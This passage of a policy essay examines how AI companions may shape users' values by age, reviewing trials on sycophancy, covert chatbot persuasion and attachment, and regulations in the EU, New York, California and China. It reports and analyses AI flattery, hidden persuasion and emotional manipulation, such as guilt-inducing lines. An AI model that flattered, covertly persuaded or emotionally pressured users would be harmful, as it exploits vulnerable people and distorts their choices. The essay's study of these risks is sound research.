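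The trial also collected data on persuasion. In the political conversations, the model argued for a policy, and participants rated their support before and after. Every week, participants discussed a moral dilemma and whether to give part of a bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues have left the results for a separate paper. Those results could show whether a model is more persuasive when people feel attached to it.

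### Turning to AI instead of people

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied sycophantic AI, which flatters its users by agreeing with them. Over three weeks, American adults had twelve conversations about personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers randomly assigned them an AI that supported whatever they said, stayed neutral or challenged them. The trial had 1,364 participants, including a control group that had no conversations.

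People normally prefer to take such problems to friends and family. On a seven-point scale, that preference was 0.37 points weaker among people who used the flattering AI than among those who used the neutral one. Users of the flattering AI also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

They were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. The control group did not answer the weekly surveys, so it is hard to tell whether flattery made people less satisfied or neutral conversations made them more satisfied.

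Shi and colleagues report a similar shift in a 28-day trial, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. They could choose both.

| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
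|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Not personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Getting used to ChatGPT can't explain the shift, since people who avoided personal topics changed little. But the groups already differed at the start, by 11 points between the top and bottom rows. With roughly 327 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Dropout is a likely reason. The study enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, and those who disliked confiding in a machine may have left the personal group more often. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, which helps, but people who stay may also be more likely to warm to AI.

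Only one of these trials used a companion app. Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 either to chat with Replika for ten minutes a day or to play word games. After three weeks, Replika had made no clear difference to loneliness or relationships overall. Users who saw it as more human-like reported a greater impact on their relationships, but this doesn't show which caused which. The sample was also too small to detect modest effects.

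None of these three papers reports in its main text whether the effects varied with age. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the effects were larger for people with weaker social ties, a more agreeable personality or more trust in AI, and found that they were not.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company could also tell a familiar chatbot to slip arguments into everyday conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 American voters who had already used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks. With some of them, the chatbot then argued for eight weeks against their view on universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

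The chatbot's hidden arguments moved users' views by 0.034 standard deviations. One open, sustained argument at the end of the study moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden arguments were brief and rare, and four in ten people never heard one. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for them were persuaded no more than the rest. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less keen to keep using it.

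This is reassuring about political manipulation, but less so about values. Only 1.8% of conversations were about economic problems, so the chatbot seldom had a chance to influence users' views on them. Users talk to companions about arguments with parents, loyalty to friends and whether to take a risk, and most of those conversations involve values.

An earlier test on the same platform gives some of the best evidence on how long such effects last. For about a week, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot tell some users that social media is good for mental health and give others a balanced account. At first the groups differed by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, 0.06 to 0.08 in the following weeks, and 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it could have been chance. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.08, so it is unclear whether the effect levelled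 off before disappearing. People who had heard the positive account were also less likely to think that scientists consider social media harmful, and this difference lasted eight weeks, longer than the differences in other beliefs.

### Influence without argument

Most companions have no instructions to argue for anything, but they could still affect values in at least three ways.

One is agreement. The steering vector that made Kirk and colleagues' model warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its average sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, across a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people's political views more extreme. Constant agreement would strengthen whatever values a user already expresses. A 50-year-old's strongest values are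 usually stable already, so agreement may add little. A 14-year-old might normally drop an opinion she is trying out after a friend laughs at it, but might keep it if a companion supports her.

A companion's replies can also imply that some values are normal without arguing for them. If a user describes a quarrel with her mother, the companion might imply the importance of independence by asking what she herself wants, or of duty by asking what her family expects of her. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, advice from the flattering AI was more self-focused and less considerate of others than advice from the other versions, although nobody had told it to promote selfishness. Questions can also be used deliberately to persuade. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to raise moral considerations through questions and comparisons when the goal was stricter judgements. Mannheim thought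 that people under about 17 take in most of their attitudes without noticing. If he was right, influence through implied values would matter most for the youngest users.

The third route is displacement, where a companion replaces people who would have said something else. A simple model shows why this could matter at any age. If each conversation moves a person some fraction of the way towards the other speaker's view, then over many conversations the person's view settles around the average of what they hear. If friends' views are at 5 on a ten-point scale and the companion's is at 8, someone who has 10% of their conversations with the companion settles around 5.3. At 30%, they settle around 5.9.

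How easily a person is influenced affects only how fast this happens. With the fractions from the London museum experiment, a child of 8 to 11 gets halfway there in about two conversations and an adult over 25 in about ten, so after a year of daily use both would be all the way there. The model leaves out any pull back towards a personal baseline, which seems to be strong in adults and would keep the older user closer to their starting point. Still, it suggests that with a daily companion, the number of other people someone talks to may matter more than their age, so a recently widowed 75-year-old and an isolated 13-year-old could both be at risk.

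So far, there is more evidence that AI companions displace people as confidants than that they reduce the time people spend together. Ibrahim and colleagues found no drop in social time over three weeks, and 93% of the young people in Gallup's survey had at least one strong in-person friendship.

### Have anyone's values changed?

These trials measured attachment, preferences for advice, views on one policy and beliefs about AI, but none reports whether people's values changed. Someone can miss a chatbot, or take its advice about a job, and still rank security, independence and tradition as before. The trials lasted at most eight weeks, and their participants were adults. No trial appears to have followed minors through weeks of companion use and measured their values before and after.

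Such a trial would need a good comparison group, because teenagers' values change so much even without a companion. Researchers could avoid introducing any child to a companion by recruiting teenagers who already use one. They could randomly give half of them a less relational version and ask both groups to rank their values at the start and a year later.

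## Age limits and other protections since 2023, set against the evidence

Governments began to restrict AI companions without waiting for such a trial. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to suspend its service in Italy because of risks to children. It later fined the app's developer 5 million euros after finding that Replika did not check users' ages, according to Reuters' *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million* (2025). The European Data Protection Board's notice *AI* shows that the breaches were all of data protection law, such as processing personal data without a legal basis. The Garante did not have to consider whether Replika was changing anyone's values, and most of the rules that followed don't address that question either.

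### What applies in December 2026

The table includes one American bill that has not become law and the age rules of two companies.

| Ages covered | Rule | Main duties | Date | Influence on values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | EU AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulative techniques; no exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social and economic situation | Since 2 February 2025 | Only if significant harm is likely |
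| All | New York, Article 47 | Refer users at risk of suicide or self-harm to help; remind users every three hours that they are talking to AI | Since 5 November 2025 | No |
| All, with more for under-18s | California, SB 243 | Self-harm protocol for everyone; for known minors, break reminders every three hours and measures against sexual content | Since 1 January 2026 | No |
| All, with more for under-14s, under-18s and older people | China, rules on human-like AI services | No manipulation or induced dependence; no virtual partners or relatives for minors | Since 15 July 2026 | Yes |
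| Under 18 | Italy, Replika case | Suspension, then a fine | February 2023 and April 2025 | No |
| Under 18 | Australia, industry codes | Keep children away from sexual and self-harm material | From 9 March 2026, in stages | No |
| Under 18 | California, SB 1119 | Time limits; alerts to parents about self-harm | Signed 10 September 2026, not yet in force | Mainly self-harm and overuse |
| Under 18 | New York, Article 48 | No flattery, claimed feelings, claimed relationships or personal opinions | From 1 January 2027 | Partly |
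| Under 18 | US GUARD Act | Ban on AI companions | Bill, through committee on 30 April 2026 | Indirectly, by preventing use |
| Under 18 | Character.AI | No open-ended chat | Since November 2025 | Indirectly, by preventing use |
| Under 13, and 13–17 | OpenAI | No users under 13; a parent's permission until 18 | Company terms | No |

California named SB 1119 after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, and self-harm is one of the law's main subjects. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators must limit how long minors can chat and alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must also either find out every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

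The state's earlier law, SB 243, nearly went further. A draft that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in 2025 would have made operators take steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators dropped that rule. It addressed dependence, and a person can depend on a companion without adopting new values from it.

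Australia's codes are narrower still. They target sexually explicit conversations and the encouragement of suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, according to *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, an announcement from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator.

The GUARD Act would end minors' exposure to AI companions. It passed committee unanimously, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. Two months later, the bill was still waiting for the full Senate, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Character.AI has voluntarily taken a similar step, banning minors from open-ended chat but still letting them use other parts of its service.

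### Three rules that come closer to values

New York's Article 48 lists twelve features that a companion may not have when it talks to a minor. They include flattery, claims to have feelings, encouragement of secrecy or isolation, and anything framed as the companion's personal opinion. The text of the bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), defines a companion broadly enough to include general chatbots. This is sensible, because in Britain far more people use general chatbots than companion apps for company.

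The clause on opinions comes closer than any other American rule to addressing influence on values, but whether it applies depends on phrasing. It would prohibit a companion from saying "I think you should put your family first", but probably not "Most people your age put their family first", which might do more to sway a 14-year-old who wants to fit in. The clause also doesn't cover questions that a companion can use to imply that independence or duty matters most. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), thinks it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

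China's rules cover adults too. They forbid services from catering to users so much that users become dependent, and from psychologically manipulating them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Providers may not design a service with the goal of controlling users' psychology. However, the rules also forbid content that goes against "socialist core values" and require training data to conform to those values (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026, a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa). The Chinese state has therefore limited companies' influence on people's values while keeping some influence for itself.

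Xin Yanyan (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (roughly, "embedding values and procedural defence"), contrasts China's approach with the first American laws. In her account, the American laws treat AI as a value-neutral tool and let users decide what kind of relationship to have with it, intervening only against extremes such as suicide. China's approach assumes that users are vulnerable and that designers should build good values in. New York's new law fits her description of American laws less well because it regulates how a companion ordinarily behaves.

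Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, and separately bans those that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to youth or old age. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. They would probably cover a companion that persuaded a lonely 80-year-old to give away her savings, but probably not one that spent three years making a 20-year-old care more about tradition and less about independence, because it is hard to say which of his actions it distorted or who was harmed.

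### Why 18?

In the American panels that Krosnick and Alwin analysed, 18- to 25-year-olds had the least stable political attitudes of any adult group. A ban that ends at 18 therefore ends just as that period begins. In the voting model of Ghitza and colleagues, political events also have their strongest lasting effect on party preference at about that age.

Those panels had no members under 18, so they can't show that legislators have protected the wrong people. The evidence on younger people comes from other studies, and most of it suggests that they are more open to influence. In the London museum experiment, susceptibility fell by a third from the 12–14 age group to the 15–18 group, and by another third to the 19–25 group. A limit at 18 therefore covers the most susceptible age groups, but the figures don't show that 18 is a better limit than 16 or 20.

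Slightly more evidence supports China's second threshold, which requires a parent's consent before children under 14 can use any human-like service. Dutch pupils aged 12 to 14 were still updating their trust in most institutions, while the trust of 16- to 19-year-olds had mostly settled. But the older group was small, and trust in doctors and the police may settle at a different age from how people rank values such as security and freedom.

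The best argument for setting the limit at 18 is that most legal systems stop letting parents and the state decide for a person at that age. This argument has little to do with openness, since a 17-year-old with unusually settled values is still a minor and a 19-year-old who often changes his mind may still vote. Legislators can use research on susceptibility to decide what to do on each side of that line, but not to decide who has the right to choose.

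An age limit also usually delays the use of AI companions rather than preventing it, and nobody knows whether the delay more often has a small or a large effect on later values. Suppose a girl starts talking to a companion at 18 instead of 14. If the values she would have picked up at 14 would have faded by 25, the delay makes little difference to her values at 30, though it may spare her other harms. The delay could matter a great deal if those values would have guided her choice of friends, her studies and her first vote, because people tend to keep views they have acted on.

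### An illustration with four users

The following calculation uses invented numbers. Four people aged 15, 21, 45 and 75 talk to a companion for a year, and some of the conversations favour independence over tradition. Their values are scored from 0 to 100.

- lasting influence = relevant conversations × shift per conversation × share that remains after ten years

The share that remains is 10% at 15, 25% at 21, 40% at 45 and 35% at 75. In case A, everyone has 100 relevant conversations, and the shift per conversation falls with age in roughly the same proportions as in the museum experiment. In case B, the 75-year-old shifts twice as much as in case A. Case C is the same as case B, except that people use companions to different degrees.

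| Age | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 3.0 | 3.0 | 80 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 2.4 |
| 21 | 100 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 5.0 | 5.0 | 100 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 5.0 |
| 45 | 100 × 0.1 × 0.40 = 4.0 | 4.0 | 50 × 0.1 × 0.40 = 2.0 |
| 75 | 100 × 0.1 × 0.35 = 3.5 | 100 × 0.2 × 0.35 = 7.0 | 30 × 0.2 × 0.35 = 2.1 |

The 75-year-old moves from third to first when she becomes easier to persuade, then back to third when she uses the companion less. The 21-year-old ranks first or second each time without having the largest shift or the largest share kept.

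Small changes to the inputs would alter these rankings. In case C, a 15-year-old who kept 21% of the change instead of 10% would overtake the 21-year-old. So would a 75-year-old who had 72 relevant conversations in the year instead of 30, as a recently widowed woman living alone easily might. No study has measured the share of the change kept, but a company could count the conversations from its own usage records. This is a reason to base some protections on how much a person uses a companion as well as on age.

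The formula also weights every point of change equally. Many people would worry more about a 2.4-point change in a 15-year-old than about a 5-point change in a 21-year-old who chose the companion knowing what it was.

### Bans for minors

The case for a ban is strongest for children, the group on which there is the least evidence. Children yield more to other people's views than adults do, they can't give full consent, and experiments on them are hard to run. A generation could grow up before there is proof. A ban is also easier to enforce than a rule about what a companion may imply about family duty.

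But a ban also removes any benefits that companions offer. ITIF argues that they can serve minors as therapists, tutors and coaches. Kim and colleagues found that the adolescents most drawn to a warm chatbot were those who got on worst with family and friends, so young people with the fewest alternatives may lose the most from a ban.

Some teenagers would also switch to other services. A ban on companion apps alone would leave ChatGPT and its rivals available for the same conversations. If mainly well-known companies obeyed a ban, teenagers could move to services that take less care. eSafety reported in March 2026 that two companion services, Nomi and Chub AI, had no staff dedicated to trust and safety.

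Researchers could use Character.AI's ban to study whether AI companions affect values. People who turned 18 just before it began kept their access, while slightly younger people lost theirs until they turned 18. Comparing the two groups' values a few years later would be fairer than comparing users with non-users, who differ in many other ways. However, people close in age would differ by only a few months of access, so the effect might be too small to detect. Comparing people a year or two apart would increase the difference in access, but also in age.

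Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers transparency and parental controls to bans. These would preserve the benefits, but they rely on parents having time to use them. They also give parents more power over a child's values, which is usually fine but can be a problem, for instance when a gay teenager in a hostile home wants to talk to someone without his father receiving a summary. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to another American bill, arguing that families differ in how they want to handle this.

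### Limits on relationship-seeking design

Regulators could instead let minors keep their companions but require those companions to be less relationship-seeking. This option has the best experimental support. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, adults became less attached to colder models, which were also less sycophantic. A teenager trying out an opinion on such a companion would therefore get less automatic agreement.

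New York has chosen this route, and its bill shows how hard the details are to get right. One clause bars unprompted questions about a user's emotions, so a companion could not ask a withdrawn 13-year-old how she is feeling. Another bars a companion from using personal or health information that is more than twelve hours old or comes from an earlier session. This would stop a company from using what a child confided earlier to deepen her attachment. Read literally, it would also stop a companion from considering that she had mentioned suicidal thoughts the day before, though the bill leaves the state's separate crisis rules in place.

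Reducing warmth may not reduce persuasion by much. In the British experiments, the instruction that made models most persuasive was to supply facts and evidence, which a cold and formal model can also do. Unless attachment makes people easier to persuade, New York's law could reduce dependence without much changing the influence on values.

### Reminders that the companion is AI

Telling users that they are talking to an AI is easy, and few people object to it. A user who thinks she is talking to a person can't judge the advice properly, and younger adolescents seem particularly likely to see chatbots as human-like.

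Most users already know they are talking to an AI, though, and knowing this did not stop some teenagers on Reddit from becoming attached or voters in the election experiments from changing their preferences. The reminders also seem poorly timed to limit lasting influence. California's comes after three hours of continuous use and China's after two, so someone who talks to a companion for twenty minutes every evening never reaches either limit, despite spending about 120 hours a year with it.

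A more useful notice would disclose the companion's aims. A rule could require companies to publish their instructions for how a companion discusses religion, family or politics, and to announce when they change them. Users would rarely read these, but journalists and researchers would. However, the instructions may not show a leaning that a model can pick up from its training data. Nobody has tested whether knowing a companion's leaning makes people less likely to absorb it.

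### Covert persuasion at any age

A rule against covert persuasion has an advantage over all the measures above because it needs no age threshold. It would protect a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old equally, without anyone having to prove their age. It would also cover middle-aged people, whom age limits leave out.

A ban on hidden arguments might prevent little, since such arguments barely influenced people in the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues. But a tiny shift in one direction across a hundred million users could decide an election. A ban would also require little change from honest companies, because they don't use hidden arguments.

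Enforcement would be the hard part, because China's and the EU's rules both require someone to identify manipulation in private conversations that regulators normally can't see. Fines also may not deter large companies. China's go up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), while New York can seek up to $25,000 for each violation of Article 48.

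Auditors could get around part of this by testing the companions with simulated users. They could create users aged 15, 21, 45 and 75, have each describe the same quarrel with a mother, and compare what the companion suggests over several weeks. Levy reports that California now requires independent audits of whether developers comply with its child safety law, so a system for running such tests may soon exist. The tests would reveal any consistent leaning in the companion's suggestions, and whether it treats young and old differently, without involving real children. Researchers would still need to follow real users to learn whether the leaning changes anyone.

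### Older people with reduced cognition

Only China's rules contain a duty specifically towards older users. Providers must guide them in healthy use, warn them prominently about risks and respond promptly to their requests for help. The rules also encourage companies to develop companions for the elderly. An earlier draft, described in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, would also have barred services from simulating an older user's relatives, but the final text has no such ban.

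Age is a poor guide to who needs help. Many 80-year-olds reason as well as they did at 50 and would rightly resent a companion that treated them as incompetent. Reduced cognition is a better guide. In the study by Tamura and colleagues, the older people who reversed their judgement on one of two moral dilemmas scored lower on most cognitive tests. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (on more precise regulation of human-like AI services), criticise China's rules for relying on a single standard of vulnerability and propose adding a person's mental condition.

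That would make protection better targeted but more intrusive, since a company would have to learn or guess which users were losing their memory. Anyone who wanted to exploit those users could use the same information. Letting people decide in advance could limit the intrusion. A woman of 70 with no impairment could choose limits that begin if a doctor later diagnoses dementia, such as no talk of money or wills and a monthly summary for her daughter. Few people make such plans, so this would help only a minority.

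None of the longer trials of companion use reported separate results for people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment. Someone who forgets a conversation by the next morning may keep very little of its effect, or may keep the feeling it produced without remembering the reasons for it. These possibilities call for different safeguards, and researchers could tell them apart by asking trial participants about both the conversation's topic and their mood a week later.

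### Age checks and privacy

A company has to check adults' ages too if it wants to keep minors out of a service. If one user in ten is a minor, nine adults have to prove their age for every minor excluded. People tell companions about their marriages, illnesses and sex lives, so a leak that linked those conversations to an identity document would be far worse than a leak from an online shop.

New York's bill tries to reduce the risk by requiring companies to offer at least one age-check method that doesn't need a government document or that keeps the user anonymous. In most cases, companies must also delete the information straight after the check. They can't accept a user's word that she is an adult, so an adult who refuses every method gets the version for minors, with no opinions and no memory for personal matters.

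California lets companies avoid age checks by giving everybody the protections meant for minors. This solves the privacy problem that age checks create, but it also restricts adults. That may be acceptable for a ban on flattery and less so for a time limit. The reason to check ages weakens as a protection becomes more useful to adults too.

### Protecting adults from influence

A 20-year-old is allowed to join or leave a religion, marry, emigrate or enlist, and any of these could change her values more than a chatbot would. If her openness justified shielding her from an AI companion, it would seem to justify shielding her from university too. Most of the women who became liberal at Bennington College stayed liberal for life. It would be strange to call that an injury just because they were young and the college persuaded them.

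Openness lets good influences in as well as bad ones. A boy who grows up with a violent father might learn from a companion that other families settle arguments differently. Trying to stay neutral doesn't stop a companion from influencing people, since even its questions can favour some values over others.

These are good objections to a law that tried to keep young adults' values as they are, but they are weaker against rules about the means of influence. Someone who is offered a reason can examine it, check it with friends and reject it. Manipulation works in other ways, for example through her loneliness or her fear of losing the relationship. Suppose a student tells his companion that he may leave his church. The companion would give him a reason to hesitate by saying "You've said that the choir is where most of your friends are", but it would be pressuring him by saying "I'd feel I was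 losing you", even if leaving were a mistake.

A rough test is whether the influence would still work if the companion explained it. If the companion added "I mentioned the choir because I think it matters to you", the student could still find the point relevant. If it added "I said that I'd feel I was losing you because people stay longer when they feel guilty", the remark would lose most of its force. The test protects a 20-year-old's right to change her mind because it allows any amount of change, as long as she could know how it came about.

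It works less well in some common cases. A companion could mislead using only true facts by choosing those that favor one side. In the most persuasive conversations Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the apparent reasons were often false. Constant agreement is neither a reason nor a trick, and many users would happily keep a companion that agreed with them even after learning why it did so.

The distinction also depends on a person's ability to weigh reasons, which varies more by individual than by age. A seven-year-old can't do much with an explanation of a company's motives, and neither can someone with advanced dementia. For them it makes sense to limit even honest persuasion and to involve a parent or a trusted relative. An 18-year-old can usually weigh reasons, but she may have less experience to weigh them against than a 50-year-old. That is a reason to make sure she hears from other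 people too, which a university, a workplace or a friend can do better than an age limit.

Scale is a separate concern. A persuasive teacher reaches a few hundred students a year, and the teacher next door may disagree with her. If one companion talks to fifty million people and slightly favours self-reliance, the whole population could drift the same way even though each conversation passed the test above and no individual user had a complaint. A remedy would have to change the market rather than individual conversations, for example by making it easy to move chat history to a rival companion with a different outlook, or by letting users choose the outlook themselves. With either remedy, some users would choose a companion that agreed with them about everything.
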